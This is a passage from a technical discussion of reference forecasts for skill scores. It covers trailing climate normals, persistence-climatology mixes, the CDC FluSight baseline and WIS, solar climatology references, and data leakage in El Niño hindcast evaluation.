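The example's trend is at the upper end of what US climate records show. Livezey and colleagues found many regions where seasonal temperature or rainfall normals had shifted by one to three standard deviations in 30 years, or roughly 0.03 to 0.1 a year. Their error of 6.04 for the strongest trend matches the 7.04 in the table, which also includes the noise in the outcome. They considered an error acceptable if it was below a quarter of the noise variance. By that standard, a 30-year normal used ten years after its end is no longer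 acceptable once the trend reaches 0.02 standard deviations a year.

Their optimal windows closely follow the cube-root rule for a trailing mean that is updated every year and estimates the normal at the end of the record.

| Trend (standard deviations per year) | Best window (years) | Error in the normal, best window | Error in the normal, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
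| 0.03 | 13.4 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 9.6 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 6.2 | 0.23 | 2.14 |

These figures assume no correlation between one year's noise and the next. Correlation lengthens the best window because neighbouring years then provide less separate information. At a trend of 0.05, the best window increases from 9.6 years with no correlation to 12.5 years with a correlation of 0.5.

At longer lead times, the reference has to include the trend. With a trend of 0.05, the best trailing mean stays within the acceptable error for 3 years ahead, a line fitted to 30 years for 7 years, and a hinge fitted to 65 years for 14 years. A modest correlation of 0.3 between years cuts these limits to 1, 1 and 4 years. An extrapolated trend is therefore likely to be quite inaccurate as a reference for decadal forecasts.

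Tests on real temperatures favour slightly longer windows than theory does. Wilks and Livezey (2013), in *Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes*, compared eleven alternatives with the annually updated 30-year mean on US temperatures for 2006 to 2012. The mean of the latest 15 years was the best single method overall. The hinge did well in spring and summer, and a hybrid that used the hinge only where the trend was strong balanced squared error and bias well. Seven years of data from one country are not enough to choose between 15 years and 10, especially because the error changes so little near the best window.

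The quality of the records also affected the ranking. In *Tracking Climate Change* (2014), Livezey reports that the 15-year mean won overwhelmingly on regional averages that still contained artificial jumps. On station records corrected for such jumps, the 15-year mean and the hinge were each best in 5 of 12 combinations of region and season. This is probably because an old jump, such as one from a station move, affects a hinge fit that goes back to 1940 but not a 15-year mean. The 15-year mean was generally too cold, as expected of an average centred more than seven years in the past.

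### The historical mean in stock-return forecasting

Economists who forecast stock returns made the opposite choice and kept the expanding mean. Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, and Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, compare each forecast with the average return up to the previous month. The resulting "out-of-sample R²" is a squared-error skill score:

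$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x}_{t-1})^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the return in month $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is the forecast and $\bar{x}_{t-1}$ is the mean of all earlier returns. Welch and Goyal found that the well-known predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, mostly failed to beat this mean. Campbell and Thompson found that many of them could beat it, by a small margin, once the forecasts had to obey simple economic restrictions.

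A short window would make a poor reference here because monthly returns are noisy. Suppose the expected return never changes and the noise is independent. After 600 months (50 years), the expanding mean has a mean squared error of $s^2(1 + 1/600)$, and a forecaster who knows the true average has a skill of 0.0017 against it. Against a trailing 12-month mean, the same forecaster has a skill of 0.077, entirely because the reference is noisier. The skill that economists argue about is often below 0.01 a month, so against a 12-month mean almost any sensible constant forecast would seem unusually skillful.

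The expected return may well drift too, but the drift would have to be large to justify a shorter window. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.5%, the formula for the best window gives 600 months when the annualized expected return changes steadily by a total of about 3 percentage points over those 50 years. With a smaller drift, the best window is longer than 50 years.

### Climatology, persistence and the mix of the two

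Trailing means work well when the noise is independent from one step to the next. In many series the noise is correlated; for example, a warm week usually follows another warm week. The latest value then helps predict the next one, even when the average is already known.

Murphy compared the three rules for this situation, and the error formulas take only a few lines to derive. Take a stationary series with variance $s^2$ and a correlation $r$ between the latest value and the target. Forecast the mean plus a fraction $k$ of the latest departure from it. The mean squared error is

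$$E(k) = s^2\left(1 - 2kr + k^2\right)$$

Setting $k = 0$ gives climatology, with an error of $s^2$. Setting $k = 1$ gives persistence, with an error of $2s^2(1-r)$, which is smaller than $s^2$ when $r$ exceeds 0.5. The error is smallest at $k = r$, where it equals $s^2(1 - r^2)$.

| Correlation $r$ | Climatology | Persistence | Optimal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
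| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Errors are in units of $s^2$. The mix helps most at a correlation of 0.5, where climatology and persistence have the same error and the mix's error is a quarter lower. At that correlation, a model with an error of 0.6 has a skill of 0.40 against both standard references but only 0.20 against the mix.

The row for zero correlation applies to long lead times. The squared error of persistence is then twice that of climatology, so its root mean square error levels off at √2 times the climatological one, as *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes. How soon persistence becomes less accurate than climatology depends on the variable. In *WeatherBench*, persistence forecasts of air temperature near the ground had a root mean square error of 3.00 degrees at three days and 3.27 at five, compared with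 3.19 for the weekly climatology. For temperature about 1.5 km up, persistence was already less accurate at three days, with an error of 4.23 against 3.50.

Under these assumptions, an evaluator who follows Murphy's rule of using the most accurate naive method must choose the mix. Murphy noted in 1992 that meteorologists had known these results for some 30 years but had mostly ignored them when evaluating forecasts. Solar forecasters were still discussing the question in 2019, when *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* tested the three references on a year of data from 32 sites and recommended the mix. A related note, *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination*, bases the choice mainly on the correlation at the forecast's lead time.

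Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, also want the most accurate naive reference, but they first require that it work on any kind of data and need no specialist knowledge. They prefer a simple method to an elaborate one that is only slightly better. Their tests count somewhat against this preference, since the best results came from an average of several methods and from a new formula that uses the latest value and an earlier one.

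How much knowledge a reference forecast should use is a matter of judgement. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, forecast El Niño from persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology, deliberately using no physical model of the ocean or atmosphere. Such a statistical scheme can still be hard to beat, and a developer might reasonably call it a model in its own right.

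In a seasonal series, the mix should apply to departures from the climatology for the date. Otherwise a January temperature would pull the forecast for April down. The mix then becomes damped persistence, with $\varphi^h$ equal to the correlation. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society uses damped persistence to supply its climate models with ocean temperatures outside the tropics (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010, *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*). In its forecasts, departures shrink to 37% of their size in three months, so if the sea is 1.5 degrees warmer than normal today, the forecast is 1.1 degrees above normal next month, 0.55 in three months and 0.2 in six.

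### The mix in a drifting series

Murphy's formulas assume that the series is stationary, so they don't hold when it has a trend. A trend moves the series away from the historical mean and makes neighbouring values look more alike than the noise alone would.

The series with $b = 0.1$ and independent noise shows both effects. Over 30 values, the trend produces a correlation of about 0.4 between neighbours. An evaluator who uses this correlation to set the weights puts 0.4 on the latest value and 0.6 on the 30-value mean, and gets an error of about 2.1, compared with 2.01 for persistence and 1.29 for a trailing mean of 6. The remedy is to remove the drift before estimating the correlation, for instance by mixing the latest value with a trailing mean or a fitted trend instead of the full historical mean.

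Kruse-Becher's forecasts of global temperature show the same problem in real data. They use annual averages from 1,152 weather stations, starting in 1920, to forecast each year from 1971 to 2020 one year ahead. The errors below are relative to those of a first-order autoregression, which forecasts a mix of the long-run mean and the latest value, with weights re-estimated each year.

| Forecast | All stations | 19 polar stations |
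|---|---|---|
| Expanding mean | 1.82 | 4.65 |
| Line fitted to all years since 1920 | 1.12 | 2.46 |
| First-order autoregression | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Persistence | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Exponentially weighted mean | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Persistence beat the autoregression, which would be surprising in a stationary series. The fitted line did badly because the trend was not linear. The average was 9.98 °C in 1920, 9.79 °C in 1970 and 11.12 °C in 2020, so a line through the whole record was too flat for most of the test. The exponentially weighted mean did best of these five, and the only methods that beat it were slightly more elaborate versions of it, by at most 0.02.

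That mean uses no climate science, yet its skill against the expanding mean is 1 − 0.74/1.82 = 0.59 on all stations and 0.85 on the polar ones. Its skill against persistence is 0.20 on all stations and 0.28 on the polar ones. The historical mean is therefore a very weak reference for polar temperatures, although it is a demanding one for stock returns.

### Level shifts and changepoints

After a sudden shift, the rules differ in how long they keep using the old level. In the earlier example, a household's electricity use jumps from 10 to 18 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose it otherwise varies by 1 kilowatt-hour from day to day. A trailing mean of ten days is too low by 8 on the first day and 7.2 on the second, and it reaches the new level after ten days. Its squared errors from the shift add up to 246. An exponentially weighted mean with the matching $\alpha$ of 0.18 responds faster at first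 but always gives the old level some weight. It is still 1.1 too low after ten days, but its squared errors add up to only 194. For persistence the total is 64, all from the first day.

However, noise in the persistence forecast adds 1 to the expected squared error each day, compared with 0.1 for the trailing mean. This extra error cancels the reduction in error from the shift after about 200 days, so persistence is the better reference only if the household's use jumps more often than about once every 200 days.

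If the evaluator knew the date of the shift, it would be best to start a new average there. Changepoint analysis estimates such dates from the data. *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity* uses an algorithm that looks for the best-fitting division of a series into segments, each with its own mean and variance. Every extra segment improves the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one. Each segment must contain at least 11 values.

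The study uses the segments to decide which stretch of a climate model's output to treat as one distribution. It uses three kinds of window: the segments themselves, a centred window as long as the typical segment, and a centred window whose length changes gradually along the series. In simulated series of 200 values with two sudden changes, the algorithm almost always found exactly two changepoints. The correct model's average CRPS should have been 0.389. It was 0.392 with the segments, 0.425 with the constant-length centred window and 0.473 when the study treated the whole series as stationary.

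Smooth drift is harder to handle. In simulated series with a gradual trend and no jumps, the algorithm still reported between four and eight changepoints because it can only fit a series of steps. With all three kinds of window, a model with too little spread then got a better CRPS than the correct model.

The algorithm also uses the values after each changepoint to find it, so an average over its segments is not a fair reference forecast. The evaluator can make it fair by rerunning the algorithm at each issue time on the data so far, but the algorithm then detects changes late. With a minimum segment of 11 values, it cannot detect the household's new level until 11 days after the jump, and by then a ten-day trailing mean no longer contains any old values.

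A fair changepoint rule is most useful when shifts are rare and the noise is large, because a short window would then waste most of the data. For example, if the household's noise were 8 kilowatt-hours instead of 1, a ten-day mean would add 6.4 to the expected squared error every day, while an average over the 100 days since the shift would add only 0.64. But a jump no larger than the day-to-day noise is much harder to detect, so the algorithm would often find it late or miss it.

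## References that forecast a whole distribution

A forecast that gives a probability for every possible value needs a reference that does the same. Climatology provides one by giving each past value for that time of year an equal probability. Persistence gives only one number, so the evaluator has to add a spread around it. In both cases the spread comes from past data and can go out of date, just as the average can.

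### The cost of a wrong spread

The CRPS has a second form that makes the effect of the spread easy to calculate:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and it keeps the score from penalizing a forecast for spread that reflects real uncertainty.

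Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the reference is a bell curve with the same centre and standard deviation $ks$. The difference between a draw and an outcome has variance $s^2(1+k^2)$, and the difference between two draws has variance $2k^2s^2$. The average size of a bell-curve variable centred on zero is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected score is

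$$E[\text{CRPS}] = s\left[\sqrt{\frac{2(1+k^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{k}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

This is smallest at $k=1$. The table's last column gives the skill of a well-calibrated forecast (one whose probabilities match how often events occur) that has the right centre and spread but no other information.

| Spread of the reference, $k$ | Expected CRPS, in units of $s$ | Skill of the calibrated forecast |
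|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single value) | 0.798 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.592 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.32 |

A reference twice as wide as it should be gives a skill of 0.14 to a forecast that contains only the usual average and range. The first row applies when an evaluator scores a probabilistic forecast against a single number, such as the climatological mean. Stating the uncertainty is then enough to give a skill of 0.29. Moderate errors in the spread have little effect, and a reference that is 50% too wide adds only 0.05 to the skill.

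In the earlier commuting example, roadworks raise the usual variation of a 30-minute journey from 2 minutes to 10. Taking these as standard deviations, a reference that still uses the old spread of 2 minutes has $k = 0.2$, and a calibrated forecast has a skill of 0.19 against it. If the roadworks end and the reference still uses 10 minutes, $k$ is 5 and the skill is 0.55.

A trend makes the spread of a trailing window too large, because the window's values vary with the trend as well as the noise. In the earlier series, with a trend of 0.1 per step and noise of 1, the latest 30 values have a standard deviation of about 1.32. If the reference had the right centre, the extra spread would give the calibrated forecast a skill of only 0.02. But the window's average also lags by 1.55, which raises the expected CRPS to about 1.12 and the skill to 0.49.

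Narrowing this lagging reference to the correct standard deviation of 1 would raise its CRPS further, to 1.18, because its centre would be just as far off, with less spread to allow for the error. An evaluator should therefore correct the centre first. If some lag remains, the spread should match the reference's past errors, which are larger than the noise in the data.

### The baseline of the US forecast hubs

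Epidemic forecasters in the United States use a reference forecast whose spread comes from its own past errors. During the pandemic, research teams sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths to a shared repository, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a similar challenge for influenza, called FluSight, in which teams now forecast hospital admissions. Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, at levels of 1%, 2.5%, 5% and so on up to 99%. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling at or below.

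Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, and Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, describe the reference, which the hubs call the baseline. It is persistence with a spread. In the influenza version, the procedure for each state is:

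1. Use the latest weekly count as the median forecast for each of the next four weeks.
2. Calculate the change from each week to the next in all the past data.
3. Add a copy of every change with the opposite sign, so that rises and falls of the same size are equally likely.
4. Smooth this distribution of changes and use it as the spread around the median.
5. Cut the distribution off at zero, since counts cannot be negative.

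If the last five counts in a state are 40, 50, 70, 60 and 80, the changes are +10, +20, −10 and +20. After step 3, the set contains −20, −10, 10 and 20, each twice. The forecast for next week has a median of 80 and, before smoothing, gives equal chances to 60, 70, 90 and 100. Without step 3, the forecast's average would be 90, because admissions have mostly been rising. Step 3 removes the direction of change from the reference, so a model gets credit for predicting whether the epidemic will grow or shrink.

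That choice also makes the baseline forecast growth and decline poorly, and its spread makes those forecasts worse. The next table shows an epidemic in which admissions double every week from 10 to 320 and then halve every week. The ranges assume no smoothing and no data from earlier seasons, which would widen them at the start of a real wave.

| Latest count | Largest past change | Baseline's range for next week | Actual count next week |
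|---|---|---|---|
| 40, rising | 20 | 20 to 60 | 80 |
| 160, rising | 80 | 80 to 240 | 320 |
| 320, at the peak | 160 | 160 to 480 | 160 |
| 160, falling | 160 | 0 to 320 | 80 |
| 40, falling | 160 | 0 to 200 | 20 |

While the epidemic doubles, each change is twice the largest before it, so the outcome always falls above the range. During the fall, the median is twice the outcome, and the range is wide because it still includes the changes near the peak. At a latest count of 40, the range is 40 wide in the rise and 200 wide in the fall.

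Models had a milder form of the same problem. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. A model can therefore lag behind an epidemic and still beat the baseline by lagging less.

The baseline also carried reporting errors forward. When a state reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, the baseline repeated the spike, and its largest errors tended to follow such weeks. Most models did not have this problem. A second naive model in the study, a random walk with simple outlier handling, still had the same overall error as the baseline.

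### How many models beat the baseline

The hubs score quantile forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS). The score for one interval is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. In an example from Cramer and colleagues, a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30. The width is 20 and the penalty is four times the miss of 10, so the score is 60. The multiplier is larger for intervals with higher coverage levels, and is 40 for a 95% interval. The WIS is a weighted sum of the scores for all 11 intervals and the error of the median. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that it approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

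Evaluators then report the relative WIS, which is the model's score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for missing forecasts. One minus the relative WIS is roughly a skill score. For COVID-19 deaths, 18 of 28 models had a relative WIS below 1. The hub's ensemble, which combines all the eligible forecasts, had a relative WIS of 0.61, a skill of 0.39. Eleven models had a lower average WIS than the baseline at one week ahead, and 19 did at four weeks. The baseline's error rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four weeks.

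For influenza, Mathis and colleagues found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23, counting FluSight's own ensemble among the winners and the baseline in the totals. Part of the increase probably came from the season. In 2022–23, national admissions rose to 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January, and repeating the latest value does badly when admissions change that quickly. Even on log-transformed counts, which reduce the effect of the season's size, the baseline's average WIS worsened from 0.40 in 2021–22 to 0.59 in 2022–23.

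Scoring log counts instead of plain counts can also change whether a model beats the baseline. One model in 2022–23 had a relative WIS of 1.88 on plain counts, the worst of any model, but 0.82 on log counts. Scoring plain counts gives most of the weight to large states and peak weeks, while scoring log counts measures roughly the percentage error. On log counts, 8 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 11 did in 2022–23.

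CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, which uses log counts as its main measure, reports that the baseline did better than nine of the 28 contributed models, so 19 at least matched it. Excluding the ensemble and the baseline from the earlier counts also gives comparable figures of 7 of 21, 10 of 16 and 19 of 28.

For 2024–25, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports a model that ranked 11th of 36 by relative WIS, with a score of 0.71, so at least 11 models beat the baseline by a wide margin. The same team's model had scored 1.10 the year before.

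Some of the models' advantage could come from the baseline's spread. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 83% of the time in 2021–22 and 74% in 2022–23. If its errors followed a bell curve, these figures would imply $k = 0.70$ and $k = 0.57$, and a calibrated forecast with no other information would have a skill of 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. The errors were not really bell-shaped, since the 50% intervals contained the outcome 49% of the time in both seasons, so the baseline's spread was about right for ordinary weeks and too narrow for extreme ones. Still, the estimate suggests that a relative WIS of 0.7 reflects much more than a better-calibrated spread.

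The 2024–25 season gives reasons for caution about assuming that a reference that continues the recent trend would be fairer. In *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, Redman and Mullany (2026) used a model that extends the dynamics of the latest weeks. It beat the baseline during the rise and the decline, but greatly overestimated the peak. Over the whole season, its average WIS for states was 191.1, against 162.8 for the baseline, a skill of −0.17. When they later capped every forecast at the highest count of the previous two seasons, the WIS fell to 142.5. That season's national peak was far above the earlier ones, so the cap was too low.

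Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, tried an even simpler method, extending a straight line through the last four weeks. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025*, this forecast was usually close but occasionally very wrong, and like the FluSight baseline it scored clearly worse than most models. Persistence is a crude reference for an epidemic, but its errors at a turning point are more limited than those of an extended trend.

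### Distributions for matching conditions

A climatological distribution can be much sharper if it includes only past values from similar conditions. This works well in solar forecasting, for example, because much of the variation in sunlight is entirely predictable. Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, compared three references at 20 sites around the world.

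The plain climatology gives every past measurement the same probability at any time of day. The other two references use clear-sky irradiance, the sunlight that would reach the ground without clouds, as estimated by a standard model. The second reference expresses each past measurement as a fraction of its clear-sky value. To forecast 10 a.m. tomorrow, it multiplies the fractions from 10 a.m. on all past days by tomorrow's clear-sky value. The third reference, the paper's own proposal, sorts past measurements into 30 bins by clear-sky irradiance and uses the bin that matches the target time. Shortly after dawn, for example, the clear-sky value might be 60 watts per square metre, and the reference would use only past measurements with clear-sky values between 40 and 80. Its distribution is then narrow and covers only low values. At midday in the tropics, the bin includes measurements from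 heavy cloud to full sun, so the distribution is wide.

They also scored a day-ahead forecast made by statistically correcting ECMWF's ensemble. The table gives the average CRPS in watts per square metre at three of the sites, and the skill calculated from it.

| Site | Plain climatology | Hour of day | Clear-sky bins | Forecast | Skill against plain | Skill against bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
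| Desert Rock, Nevada | 175.0 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 25.6 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Fouillole, Guadeloupe | 140.1 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Tenerife | 199.6 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 0.80 | −0.16 |

In Tenerife, the forecast is worse than a reference that combines old measurements with the position of the sun, although it seems excellent against the plain climatology. With the plain climatology as the reference, Desert Rock also seems harder to forecast than Fouillole, even though the desert sky is usually clear. Across the 20 sites, the plain climatology's CRPS explained only 6% of the variation in the forecast's CRPS, compared with 56% for the hour-of-day reference and 63% for the binned one.

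The binned reference has a small advantage that a real forecast could not have, because its distributions come from the same measurements it has to predict. So a skill of −0.02 is too close to zero to mean much.

Le Gal La Salle and colleagues also require a reference's CRPS at a site to be nearly the same across evaluation periods. This is reasonable for sunlight over a few years, but a climatology cannot satisfy it if the series drifts. If a site becomes cloudier, sorting by clear-sky irradiance does not help, because the old measurements in every bin are too sunny. The evaluator then has to limit each bin to recent data, which leaves fewer values for estimating the distribution.

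Influenza has a seasonal cycle too, but its timing and size vary much more from year to year. Delphi built climatological distributions from the matching weeks of past seasons, leaving out two unusual pandemic seasons. When it pooled all states, the 90% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, but the forecasts were quite inaccurate, presumably because the intervals were very wide. A reference distribution can therefore have correct coverage and still be easy to beat.

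Delphi also mixed climatology with the straight-line forecast, a distributional version of Murphy's mix. The weight on climatology grew with the lead time and towards the extreme quantiles, where four weeks of data provide little information. The mix was competitive while admissions were rising but fell behind at the peak and afterwards, probably because the season was larger and longer than those in its climatology.

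Historical distributions are hard to beat when recent data add little. In CDC's 2020 and 2022 West Nile virus challenges, teams forecast each county's annual total of severe cases. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple historical baselines repeatedly outperformed more complex models in those challenges. In the paper's own weekly forecasts for one Arizona county, all four models beat a historical baseline for human cases in nearly every year. But for infection in mosquitoes, the two models that left out birds, which carry the virus, did worse than the baseline in all 15 years.

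### Categories that go out of date

Categorical forecasts reduce the distribution to a few probabilities, and their thresholds can also go out of date. As calculated earlier, warming by half a standard deviation raises the chance of "above normal" from 33% to 53%. Warming by one standard deviation raises it to 72%, and warming by two raises it to 94%, so "above normal" no longer describes anything unusual.

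If an event happens with frequency $p$ and the reference always gives it probability $q$, the reference's expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The second term is the penalty for an outdated probability. Updating $q$ and moving the thresholds both remove this penalty, but they can give different results for a forecaster who knows more than the trend.

Suppose weekly temperatures follow a bell curve, and a well-calibrated forecaster knows the present average and can predict a quarter of the remaining variance. The table gives the forecaster's Brier skill for "above normal", with warming since the period that set the old thresholds measured in standard deviations.

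| Warming | Old thresholds, reference at 33% | Old thresholds, updated reference | Moved thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The forecaster's ability is the same in every row. Without correction, the skill rises to 0.88, nearly all of it from the trend. The two remedies agree closely up to a warming of about one standard deviation. Beyond that, the updated reference gives a lower skill because the forecaster's task has changed. When 94% of weeks are "above normal", the forecaster has to identify the few exceptions, which is harder than separating the warmest third from the rest. With only about three exceptions a year, the score would also depend heavily on chance.

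Moving the thresholds keeps the difficulty constant, so it is better for comparing a model's skill across decades or regions. But an evaluator can apply it to old forecasts only if the archive contains the full distribution or the individual ensemble members, because a stored "60% chance of above normal" refers to the old threshold. Updating the reference works with any archive, and it keeps thresholds that have a physical meaning, such as the temperature at which a railway must slow its trains.

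Both remedies need an estimate of the present climate, which usually lags behind the actual climate. In the earlier warming example, thresholds based on the 20-year climatology would be about 0.3 °C too low. Where weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °C, this makes the chance of "above normal" 37%, and the effect on skill is negligible. Where the standard deviation is only 0.6 °C, as it may be in parts of the tropics, the thresholds are half a standard deviation too low and the chance is 53%.

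A change in spread also distorts the categories. If the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same, the chance of "near normal" falls from 33% to 17%, and each outer category rises to 41%. Shifting both thresholds by the change in the average would not correct this. Recalculating the thresholds as quantiles of recent data corrects for changes in both the average and the spread, although quantiles are noisier than an average from the same number of values.

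## Keeping the evaluation period out of the reference

Every reference forecast must use only data that were available at the issue time. A 1991–2020 climatology meets this requirement for a target in 2024 but not for one in 2010. In a hindcast study the whole record is in one file, so it is easy to average over years after the issue time by mistake. The same requirement applies to any correction that the evaluator makes to the model's forecasts.

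When data from the evaluation period leaks into the reference, the reference becomes more accurate than any real forecast of its kind could have been, so the model's skill score comes out too low. Leakage into the model's forecasts makes the score too high. Some evaluations contain both errors, which rarely cancel.

### Averages that include the target

A centred window makes the target part of its own forecast. A centred seven-day mean, for example, covers the target day and three days on either side. Its advantage is that it has no lag, because a steady trend cancels out.

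Suppose the values are a constant mean plus independent noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $s^2$. In a centred mean of $n$ values, the target has a weight of $1/n$, and the error is

$$e = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\varepsilon_0 - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i \neq 0}\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the target's own noise. The expected squared error is

$$E = s^2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 + \tfrac{n-1}{n^2}\right] = s^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

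A forecaster who knows the true mean has an error of $s^2$, and no real forecast can do better when the noise is independent. The forecaster's skill against the centred mean is therefore

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{1-1/n} = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

The skill is −0.17 for a window of 7 and −0.03 for a window of 31. In the earlier series with a trend of 0.1 per step, the forecaster who knows the trend has a skill of 0.22 against a trailing mean of 6 values and −0.17 against a centred mean of 7.

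Autocorrelation makes the problem worse because the values near the target resemble it. Suppose the correlation between values is $r$ at one step, $r^2$ at two steps and so on. The best one-step forecast is then Murphy's mix of the mean and the latest value, with an error of $s^2(1-r^2)$. The table gives the skill of this forecast.

| Correlation $r$ | Against the true mean | Against a centred mean of 31 | Against a centred mean of 7 |
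|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.50 |

When the correlation between consecutive days is 0.8, the best forecast anyone could issue seems much worse than a seven-day average centred on the target day, with a skill score of −0.50. Removing the target from the average raises the score only to −0.10, because the values just before and after the target still contain most of the information about it.

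When the window is long and the series does not drift, including the target in its own reference has little effect. The mean flow, hydrologists' default reference, usually covers thousands of days, but it still reflects the average level of the evaluation period, which a forecaster would not have known.

Climate evaluations often use short windows. In *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, Roberts and Leutbecher (2024) work out how this affects anomalies, which are departures from a climatology. If the climatology averages $M$ years including the target year, the variance of the observed anomalies is too small by a factor of $(M-1)/M$. If it leaves out the target year, the variance is too large by a factor of $M/(M-1)$. With five years of hindcasts, the choice can change the ratio of a forecast's spread to its error by 12% in either direction.

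An evaluator can undo the effect by multiplying by the inverse factor, provided the years are independent. The correction fails when the climatology combines neighbouring dates. ECMWF's operational subseasonal forecasts, for example, use a model climatology built from hindcasts for all dates within a week of the forecast date. These hindcasts cover overlapping weather, so they contain less information than the same number of independent hindcasts would.

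### Leakage into El Niño hindcasts

Risbey and colleagues' paper on El Niño is the most detailed study of leakage into the model's forecasts. El Niño and La Niña are the warm and cold phases of a natural swing in tropical Pacific temperatures. The swing is usually measured by the sea surface temperature in the Niño-3.4 region, a box in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific.

A climate model starts close to the observed ocean temperature and then drifts towards its own average climate, which may be too warm or too cold. To correct for this bias, forecasters subtract the model's average forecast for the same calendar month and lead time, and treat the remainder as the predicted anomaly. The paper tests which years should go into that average. It uses nine climate models with hindcasts from 1982, with 1982–1998 as the training period and 1999 onwards as the test period.

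| Method | Average subtracted from the forecasts | Uses data from after the issue time? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Observed average for 1982–1998, so the model's bias remains | No |
| Unfair | Model's average over the test period | Yes |
| Cross-validated unfair | The same, without a block of up to seven years centred on the target | Yes |
| Fair | Model's average over 1982–1998 | No |
| Sliding | Model's average over the latest 17 years | No |
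| Growing | Model's average over all years since 1982 up to the forecast | No |

The observed anomalies always use the same years as the forecast anomalies. A test-period average leaks later information into the forecast it corrects, because many of its hindcasts started from observations made after that forecast.

Risbey and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts by counting how often each was closer to the observed temperature, and checked the count against what coin tosses would give. Their reference was a linear regression that predicts the target month's temperature from the current month's. At three months ahead with the fair correction, four of the climate models were about as good as the regression and the others were a bit worse. With the unfair correction, the differences were mostly within the range of chance.

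Comparing the fair and unfair versions of each model shows the effect more clearly. In forecasts six months ahead, the unfair version was more skilful for eight of the nine models, and for four of them it was more skilful in about 80% of the comparisons.

The rankings changed too, and two models that were among the most skilful at six months with the unfair correction were among the least skilful with the fair one. The ranking changed much less among the three fair versions. Using the unfair correction on every model can still favour some of them, because a model gains more from it if its bias has changed more. This weakens the common defence that the unfair method does no harm as long as the evaluator treats every model alike.

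Most models' bias had become warmer between the two periods, although the Niño-3.4 region itself had cooled slightly. One model's fair anomalies were about 1 °C too warm on average at a six-month lead, twice the 0.5 °C threshold for an El Niño. Subtracting an average over the test period removes such a shift exactly, which an average over 1982–1998 cannot do. The advantage of using the test-period average grows with lead time because the model has longer to drift.

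### Removing the years around the target

Forecasting guidelines often recommend cross-validation, in which the evaluator leaves out the forecast being corrected when calculating the average. Since neighbouring years resemble each other, some researchers leave out about three years. Risbey and colleagues tried leaving out blocks of one, three, five and seven years, and even with seven years removed, the corrected forecasts were almost identical to the unfair ones.

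Leaving out a block stops the target and its neighbours from influencing the average, which helps with autocorrelation like that in the table above. But most of the unfair advantage came from a change in bias that the whole test period shared. If a model's bias is 1 °C higher throughout a 17-year test period than before it, and the evaluator leaves out seven of those years, the other ten still have the 1 °C shift, and subtracting their average removes it.

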